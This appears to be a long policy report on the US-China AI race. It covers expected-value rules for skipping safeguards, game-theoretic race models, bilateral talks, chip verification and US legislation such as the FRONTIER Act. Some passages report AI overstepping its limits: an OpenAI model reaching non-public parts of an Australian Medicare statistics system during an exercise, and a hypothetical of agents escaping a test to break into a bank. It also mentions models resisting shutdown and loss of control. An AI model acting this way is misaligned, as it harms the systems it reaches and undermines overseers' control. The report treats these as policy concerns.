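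Trump's condition that safeguards not leave the United States a deep second depends on the argument that competition with China justifies accepting AI risks. He would not need that argument if the country could manage every danger without losing ground. Anyone who rejects a safeguard because it would leave the country a deep second, however much danger it removes, must believe that being a deep second is worse than that danger. They must also believe that China would keep going, because a safeguard that slowed both countries equally would leave neither behind.

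### A rule for deciding

Extra risk is worth taking only if:

*added chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe < added chance of being first × value of being first*

The value of being first is how much better off the United States would be in first place than in second.

Suppose officials are deciding whether to skip a 60-day training pause that would use up 30 days of a 120-day lead. If the United States has a 90% chance of coming first with the full lead and a 50% chance with none, and the chance falls evenly in between, each day of lead adds a third of a percentage point. Skipping the pause would then add 10 points to the chance of coming first. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, and the pause would remove a fifth of it, skipping the pause would add 2 points to that risk.

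If the harm from a catastrophe is 100 and coming second is a tenth as bad, the value of being first is 10. In that case, skipping the pause has an expected loss of 2 and an expected gain of 1, so officials should keep the pause. The other rows change one input at a time.

| What changes | Added chance of catastrophe | Added chance of being first | Value of being first | Expected loss | Expected gain | Skip the safeguard? |
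|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 points | 10 points | 10 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Second place is half as bad as catastrophe | 2 points | 10 points | 50 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| The risk is 1%, not 10% | 0.2 points | 10 points | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | Yes |
| The safeguard costs 3 days, not 30 | 2 points | 1 point | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | No |

Because the rule only multiplies, doubling one input has the same effect as doubling any other on the same side of the comparison. The result therefore depends most on the input with the widest plausible range, which here is the value of being first. That value could be close to zero if China would merely have the better model for a few months, or 100 if a Chinese victory meant permanent domination and one thought that as bad as extinction. In this example the answer changes at 20, and officials cannot use a benchmark to determine whether the value is above or below that.

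The size of the risk matters almost as much, so Trump's claim that people exaggerate it is important. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, skipping the pause is the better choice even if finishing second to China is only a tenth as bad as catastrophe. Two people can therefore agree on how much a safeguard would delay American companies and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

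The rule treats the danger as a given, but competitors can create it by cutting corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how this happens. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can trade safety for speed. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Each team draws it at random between 0 and *µ*.
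- *µ* sets how much capability matters. If it is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect that probability. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Enmity, *e*, is therefore what a team loses if a rival succeeds instead, divided by what it loses in a disaster. The first row of the table above corresponds to an *e* of 0.1.

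Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

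With two teams, full enmity and a *µ* of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Putting other values into the formulas, again with *µ* at 1.5, gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
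| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Hostility always increases the danger. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises that safety level to 0.6. People who want better relations with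 China and people who want a bigger American lead can therefore both cite this formula.

These percentages depend on the model's simplifying assumptions and are not forecasts. Teams in the model choose their safety level once and cannot pause, copy each other or make a deal. All feel the same enmity, and more safety always slows them down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a product work at all. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe a government that prefers a disaster to its rival's success.

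### What later models change

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that publishing every competitor's capability is more dangerous than keeping it private only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. The paper examines races in which the stronger competitor usually wins but is not certain to. In these races, rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners if they learn that they are close.

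American and Chinese developers already know from benchmarks that they are only months apart. If leaders also believe that "whoever wins AI wins", they are in the most dangerous version of the race. Convincing them that a lead of a few months does not settle the outcome would reduce the danger without any change to the technology.

Trager (2024) points out in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a country that overestimates its rival's technology may put too much into capability, which increases the risk. Many American politicians overestimated the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, when they believed in a "missile gap" in its favour. The Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, and the United States was ahead. Trump has, if anything, underestimated China's AI, because his figure of one year for the American lead is longer than most measurements.

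*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers can catch a rival who cheats on safety. Two teams share a market in proportion to their speed. An unsafe team works faster, but if it is caught, the safe team takes the whole market. An unsafe team that is 1.5 times as fast gets 60% of the market if nobody notices, compared with 50% if it had played safe. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the risk of an accident, cheating on a safe rival lowers a team's expected share once the chance of detection is above about 17%. Even fairly poor monitoring could therefore remove the incentive to cheat, provided that being caught really means losing everything, which is far from certain between two great powers.

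People may also race for reasons beyond the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but they built up a risk to the participant's winnings, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers attributed unsafe choices partly to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just to a taste for risk. The participants were not governments and endangered only their own winnings, but the result is still a reason to be careful with talk of losing a race.

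*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies rather than countries. Three laboratories go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, it takes 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so those two figures are assumptions, not findings.

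AI laboratories have a reason to go too fast because each bears only part of the danger it adds by speeding up. In most of Gan's calculations, competition for a commercial prize matters more. If one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so its restraint achieves far less than a common rule would.

Some of the pressure on American developers comes from other American developers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after doing research there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A US law could reduce this pressure without Beijing's cooperation, but slowing all American companies would still shrink their lead over China.

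### The case for staying ahead

Many defenders of racing China stress ordinary national interests. In *America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race*, Gingrich (2026) warns of a weaker economy and a country vulnerable to its adversaries. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump against Amodei's call to slow down. These interests are good reasons to want to finish first, but they do not show that finishing second would be nearly as bad as an AI catastrophe.

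A better argument is that the danger remains if China wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. If Chinese developers are less careful, an American delay could raise the total risk.

Suppose the training pause reduces the risk from an American victory from 10% to 8%, but also lowers the chance of an American victory from 90% to 80%. If a Chinese victory carries a 20% risk, the pause reduces the total risk from 11% to 10.4%, a reduction of only 0.6 points rather than 2. If a Chinese victory carries a 30% risk, the pause raises the total from 12% to 12.4%. On safety grounds alone, the pause stops being worthwhile when a Chinese victory is about 2.6 times as dangerous as an American one without the pause.

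CAISI's test of DeepSeek's safeguards is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. But the test measured how well models resist misuse, not whether they stay under human control, which American models have also failed to do. A ratio of 2.6 is possible, but nobody has shown it.

Others want the United States to build a lead so that it has time to slow down for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a comfortable American lead would leave room to do this at the critical moment, while a lead of a couple of months would not. His argument is consistent with the formula of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a leader with a larger margin chooses more safety.

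By Gan's rough estimate, each month of safety research at the normal rate reduces the remaining danger by about 8%, so four months would reduce it by about 29%. This leaves out the danger from models already in use during the wait. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger arises in the second half of the climb in capability, which at full speed takes only the last three months of the race. If that is right, it makes sense to save the lead until late in the race.

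The plan works only if the leader stops, and it might not. American companies may be closer to each other than to China, and none would want to stop first. Officials may not recognise the critical moment. A government that has spent years calling the lead vital may find it hard to give up that lead. Trump's condition in November would permit the plan, but his stricter test in May would not.

### Would the first owner control it?

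In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticises a claim he attributes to Amodei, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He asks how a small advantage in frontier models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter. One reply is that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one before the rival catches up.

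That reply raises Bauschard's harder question of why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all those other factors irrelevant. An uncontrolled system would harm its owner along with everyone else, so a country would gain nothing from being the first to lose control. Hubinger gave a reason to worry about this in a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), where he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

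Defenders of racing can answer that loss of control is not certain. If the chance is 10%, the winner still has a 90% chance of owning something enormously valuable. They can add that weaker systems, which people can control, may already be decisive in hacking or war. Bauschard himself wants democracies to keep enough capability to deter aggression and defend themselves, and he does not want the United States to stop while China continues.

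The answer works well if the risk is 10% but badly if it is 50%. It also makes safety research part of winning, because an American president needs to be able to control the system. Deterrence is a smaller goal than domination, and a country can achieve it while level with its rival or slightly behind. Bauschard's aim therefore fits "not a deep second" better than "whoever wins AI wins".

### Does American speed drive Chinese speed?

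The race argument assumes that China's pace is fixed, but critics say that faster American progress speeds China up by giving its developers more to learn from and copy. Fear may also speed China up. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. China's leaders can already read American intentions on the White House website, where the menu on the page for *ICYMI* (2026), a 19 November press release, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities.

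If the critics are right, the decision rule overstates the gain from skipping a safeguard. If Chinese developers speed up by one day for every two days American developers save, skipping the 30-day delay preserves only 15 days of the lead, and the added chance of being first falls from 10 points to 5. Both countries would also reach dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

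The reply is that China has its own reasons to develop AI. In 2017, years before ChatGPT, its government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its companies also compete fiercely with each other, and would continue to do so if America slowed down. Their pace is also limited by chip supply, which Beijing cannot increase just because it feels more threatened.

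American policy probably affects how fast China develops AI more than whether it does so. The critics' argument is therefore a good reason to expect less benefit from racing, but not to expect China to stop if the United States does.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China may be in a different AI race from the United States. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, suggests that Xi might answer an American request to slow down by telling Trump to fix his own runaway AI. The Chinese government's main plans are about putting AI to use. Under the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, it aims to spread AI agents and smart devices throughout the economy, with more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Its May 2026 opinions on AI agents also emphasize putting AI to use.

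If adoption is China's main aim, the race argument is much weaker. Delaying the training of the next American frontier model would not give China superintelligence, because China would not be rushing to build it. The United States could still lose markets and influence, but it would have to compete for them with cheap, reliable products. Safeguards on the most advanced models would have little effect on that competition, and might help if customers wanted products they could trust.

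Chinese companies are more ambitious than these plans suggest. Liang Wenfeng has said DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate aim. Both companies build frontier models, and the gap of a few months suggests they are trying hard to keep up. A government that cares mostly about adoption could also change its priorities, and would then start only slightly behind.

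It seems that Beijing mainly wants AI for its economy and armed forces, while some leading Chinese companies want superintelligence and the state lets them try to build it. China can be committed to AI and still fear it, as its safety framework shows, although Smith thinks someone needs to make China "properly scared". If the Chinese government feared losing control of AI, it would have its own reason to slow down, and it would be harder to argue that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does.

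## Could the United States and China agree on common limits?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has proposed a binding limit on how fast both countries develop AI. Such a limit would fit Trump's condition much better than a US-only rule, because slowing both countries equally would preserve the American lead. The main difficulty is checking compliance. Satellites can find a large data centre, but nobody has a proven way to show what its chips are computing without trusting the owner.

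### What a common limit does to the lead

If American developers are delayed by *c* days and Chinese developers by a fraction *f* of that, a US lead of *L* days becomes *L* − *c* + *fc* days. The table assumes a lead of 120 days and uses hypothetical delays.

| Delay to US research | China ignores the limit | China bears half the delay | China bears all of it | Chinese share needed to avoid second place |
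|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | US 60 days ahead | US 90 days ahead | US 120 days ahead | None |
| 180 days | US 60 days behind | US 30 days ahead | US 120 days ahead | 33% |
| 360 days | US 240 days behind | US 60 days behind | US 120 days ahead | 67% |

Patchy Chinese compliance could therefore be enough, because under the 180-day limit the United States would still be ahead even if Chinese developers avoided more than half of the delay.

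But the same rule can delay the two countries by different amounts. A fixed waiting period before companies use each new model would probably slow both sides about equally. A ceiling on how capable models may be would slow the United States more, because American developers would reach it first and then wait while the Chinese caught up. The resulting tie would satisfy what Trump told Douthat in November, but not what he said in May, when he wanted nothing to get in the way of the American lead.

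Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2040* proposal, suggested letting companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. If both countries adopted that cap, the one with more chips would keep its advantage. Based on figures from Pilz and colleagues, American researchers would still have about five times as much computing performance to work with as Chinese researchers.

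Washington would therefore have reason to prefer a percentage limit, while Beijing would have reason to prefer a ceiling. A percentage limit is also hard to check, because inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary customer service inside every large company.

### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

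In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It included no means of verification and probably required neither side to give anything up, since there is no sign that either wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch.

### The Trump and Xi meetings of 2026

Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University (2026) said the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. CSIS, a Washington research institute, was more suspicious of Beijing's motives. Its *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) said China wanted to buy time and forestall new US tariffs and export controls.

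The first concrete plan came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 20 September, he proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The officials discussing AI safety therefore work mainly on tariffs, which may help them strike bargains but gives them little technical expertise.

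Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late on the night of 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical apart from the name. The White House wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI", even though the White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. If the two governments can't use the same name, they could easily disagree about what counts as an incident, which Berkowitz (2026) pointed out neither had explained in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI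 tensions*. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as a future American proposal, so the leaders had apparently agreed to have a channel before anyone had settled how it would work.

Trump told Douthat that Xi had left about two weeks earlier, but Xi was back in Beijing on 26 September, six weeks before the broadcast. An earlier recording date cannot explain the difference, because Douthat asked about the 3 November election, which was more than five weeks after Xi left.

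Two days after the broadcast, Bessent described the new arrangement in a speech in New York. According to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*, the two countries would share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command and alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent did not commit to slowing development. His plan fits poorly with Trump's claim that China has no guardrails, since a country with no guardrails would have no testing practices to share.

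### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but its account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

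Bessent described a firmer agreement the next day. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it. Bessent may have been describing a private understanding, or he may have inferred a lot from Xi's general remark about human control. Even if his account is right, officials would have to define "major" and decide whether a soldier who approves a machine's plan within seconds counts as "involved".

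Trump's speech in Shenzhen was less encouraging. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), relying on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the wording as "globalist regulation".

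If Trump said "robust", he took back much of what he had told Douthat 11 days earlier. He more likely said "globalist", because EconoTimes also reported that he opposed global rules. In that case, he rejected international rules but left room for American ones. He could still accept a deal between two governments, though probably not an international body with power over American companies.

The two countries still disagreed about chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug between the leaders, but no settlement of the chip dispute. Their fourth meeting of the year is due in mid-December at the G20 summit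 in Miami.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Other governments have tried to make progress without the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

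Signing the Paris Call would have put the United States at almost no disadvantage in the race with China, since a company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The call would have easily met Trump's condition, so that condition cannot explain why the United States stayed out, and his dislike of international rules is a better explanation.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He was asking for more than the Paris Call offers, and from many more countries, including the United States and China. Four days earlier, Trump had said in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow such regulation.

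Xi has been friendlier to the idea. EconoTimes reports that he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at an AI conference in July. His support commits China to little as long as American opposition blocks the rules, so it is weak evidence that China would accept foreign inspectors.

### What an agreement could cover

The incident channel is the easiest place to start because it doesn't have to slow anyone down. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might retaliate. Through the channel, American officials could quickly explain what had happened and help the bank shut the agents out.

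For that to work, both sides need someone on duty and a shared threshold for when to call. Public statements specify neither the staffing nor the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

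An incident in June shows how hard the threshold is to set. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The harm was apparently small and affected neither the United States nor China, but the same behaviour in a Chinese hospital would alarm the Chinese government. A threshold based only on damage would miss such an incident, while one that counted every escape from a test environment might produce so many calls that officials stopped taking them seriously.

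Sharing test methods would come next. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. For example, officials could compare how they measure whether a model resists shutdown, without sharing the questions they use to test its knowledge of biological weapons. This would also easily meet Trump's condition.

More demanding agreements could require both countries to test models before release, stop companies from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of danger, or make companies wait before using new models for their own research. A cap on training would go furthest, but it would also create the strongest temptation to cheat, because a country that secretly exceeded it could take the lead.

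### How each side could check

| Method | Detects | Misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, from sales records and a register | Large purchases and chips that disappear | Smuggled chips, unreported Chinese production, and how owners use their chips | Sales records exist, but there is no shared register |
| Data-centre inspection | False declarations at known sites | Undeclared sites and activity between visits | Technically possible now, but there is no treaty or inspectorate |
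| Energy use, from satellites and grid data | Large sites, including undeclared ones | What the chips are doing, and small scattered sites | Usable now, mostly without the other side's consent |
| On-chip reporting | A chip's location and, in future, its work | Chips without the feature or with a disabled one | Location checks are close to ready, and checks on work are still research |

Counting chips is a good start because so few companies can make the best ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the leading American designs. But Huawei has its chips made in China, so Beijing would have to open factory records. Smuggled chips would also be hard to track. The median estimate is that 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, more than the 100,000 with which xAI opened its Colossus data centre that year, although the smuggled chips went to many buyers.

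Running those chips in one place would take a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would use about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment at a site that size. Newer frontier data centres are larger still, so they would be harder to hide.

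A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. Nvidia has built location software that its customers can choose to run.

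In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are doing. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret project uses a share *p* of the chips and inspectors choose *n* at random, the chance that they miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the project uses 5% of the chips and inspectors sample 60, that chance is about 5%. The calculation is the same whether a country has ten thousand chips or a million, but it works only if the secret project runs on declared chips.

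Newer training methods have made this kind of check harder. Developers now train models largely by having them attempt tasks and rewarding their successes. Most of the computing goes into generating those attempts, and it looks very much like the computing used to answer customers. A limit on how many chips a company may own or connect would therefore be easier to check than a limit on training.

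Each country would also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and they would be unlikely to welcome a chip designed to report to foreign inspectors. American companies would likewise object to Chinese inspectors near their models' weights.

The checks would not have to be perfect. If the United States paused completely and China secretly continued at its normal pace, China would need about 120 days to catch up. Inspectors or intelligence agencies would have that long to notice, and American developers could then resume work. That is plenty of time to find a new data centre the size of a small town, but perhaps not a project hidden among ordinary work at a declared data centre. If AI were already speeding up AI research, China might catch up sooner.

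### Would Beijing cheat or stall?

There are good reasons to doubt that China would keep to an agreement on AI limits. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised President Barack Obama that China would not support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, but within three years American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for discussing AI incidents would be of little use if China refused to answer it in a crisis.

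China may be more likely to stall in negotiations than to cheat on an agreement. China gains from talks even if they achieve nothing, because Washington may hold back new export controls while they continue. If CSIS is right about Beijing's aims, long negotiations would serve them well. But the US tightened chip controls just before Shenzhen, so the tactic has not worked very well so far.

A treaty without inspections would be a mistake. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and after signing it in 1972, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades.

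Beijing has reasons to distrust Washington too. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether an American president would keep to a limit on AI once it became inconvenient. Bessent has said that US laboratories need to keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which doesn't suggest much interest in slowing down together.

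### Why both might comply

Neither government wants to lose control of its own AI, and the harm from a runaway system would cross borders. In Shenzhen, Xi raised the issue of human control of AI with no obvious benefit to himself. A leader who believes that a rival's AI could escape has a reason to accept limits on his own in exchange for limits on the rival's.

The two countries' positions also give them different reasons to make a deal. China has fewer advanced chips and would expect to fall further behind in an all-out race for computing power. The United States is only months ahead and could lose that lead to a theft or a Chinese breakthrough. A limit with good verification would protect China from falling further behind and the United States from losing its lead.

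Rivals have kept such agreements before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. They eliminated 2,692 of them by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. But missiles are much easier to count than training runs, and the treaty came after decades of negotiation, while Washington and Beijing are still deciding who their points of contact will be.

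A serious limit would probably also need a trade. The obvious American offer is looser export controls in return for inspections, but Bessent left the controls out of his September proposal. The offer may also appeal less to China than it once did. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips while China built up its own industry, although he thought that industry was probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, Beijing has chosen to accept worse chips for years to avoid depending on the United States, and a promise of more H200s is unlikely to persuade it to let American inspectors into its data centres.

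## Which US guardrails would meet Trump's condition, and can they become law?

Most of the AI safeguards that members of Congress have proposed would meet Trump's condition. Child-safety rules, transparency laws and testing before release would slow frontier research by days rather than months, and security standards for model weights would help protect the US lead. A long halt to frontier research or a broad ban on using AI to build better AI would not meet the condition unless China stopped too. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from 3 January 2027, but to make any of these safeguards law they will need Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

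### Child-safety rules for chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that a chatbot is AI if users could mistake it for a person, and must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users known to be minors to take a break. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter federal bill in October 2025. Their GUARD Act would make companies verify users' ages and bar minors from using AI companions.

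These rules require changes to a product, which companies can make while researchers train the next model. They would pass even the stricter test Trump applied in May. Chinese companies already have to follow similar rules.

Child-safety guardrails are the easiest to agree on. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that committees in both the House and the Senate have held hearings on chatbots and children. Trump also exempted child safety when he asked for legislation to override state AI laws. But a child-safety law does nothing about a model that can hack a bank, so Congress could pass one in 2027 and claim to have acted on AI without changing anything about frontier models.

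### Transparency and incident reports

Three states already regulate the companies that build frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires such reports within 72 hours. Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Illinois has the first law requiring annual independent safety audits.

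Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, want a federal version. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly a month's work for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties:

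- **Every frontier developer** must publish a report on a new model's abilities, uses and risks by the time it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control.
- **Large developers** have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, undergo a yearly independent audit, and report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.
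- **Very large developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. They must also retain an outside evaluator, licensed by the Commerce Department, who can see unredacted records at any time.

Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill concerns only very large harms. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The $129 million fraud that the Justice Department announced in November would fall well below the $1 billion threshold.

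Companies can do nearly all of this work alongside research. If it took 1% of a company's research effort, the United States would lose less than four days a year, and a 120-day lead would last more than 30 years. The 1% is a guess, but at 5% the lead would still last more than six years. Developers could also redact their public reports to protect trade secrets and national security, so the bill would not force them to tell Chinese rivals how their models work.

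Trahan says California's law has already "debunked" the argument about China, since it has been in effect since January and the state is still home to many top AI companies. That is good evidence that such a law does not drive developers away. The law could still have slowed them by a week or two, which nobody could detect when estimates of the US lead differ by months. California's experience is also only weak evidence about the effects of stricter laws.

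The outside evaluators would accept a developer's precautions if a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". The summary doesn't specify whether staying ahead of a Chinese rival counts as a benefit. If it does, a company that considers second place almost as bad as a disaster could justify a great deal of risk.

### Security standards for model weights

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers' safety frameworks to cover the security of model weights and meet minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write within 180 days. A company might have to limit which employees can copy the weights, store them on separate machines and watch for unusually large data transfers.

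Such checks slow researchers down a little. But as with Anthropic's pause, losing three or four days a year would be worthwhile if the rule lowered the yearly chance of theft by about three percentage points. That seems achievable, because foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to want these files. Security standards are therefore the one guardrail here that even someone who cared only about beating China should support.

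Each outside evaluator with access to unredacted records is another person a foreign government could bribe or recruit. The Commerce Department could reduce this risk by vetting evaluators as a condition of their licence.

### Testing before release

Hawley and Blumenthal also introduced a testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over information about a model on request. A company that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

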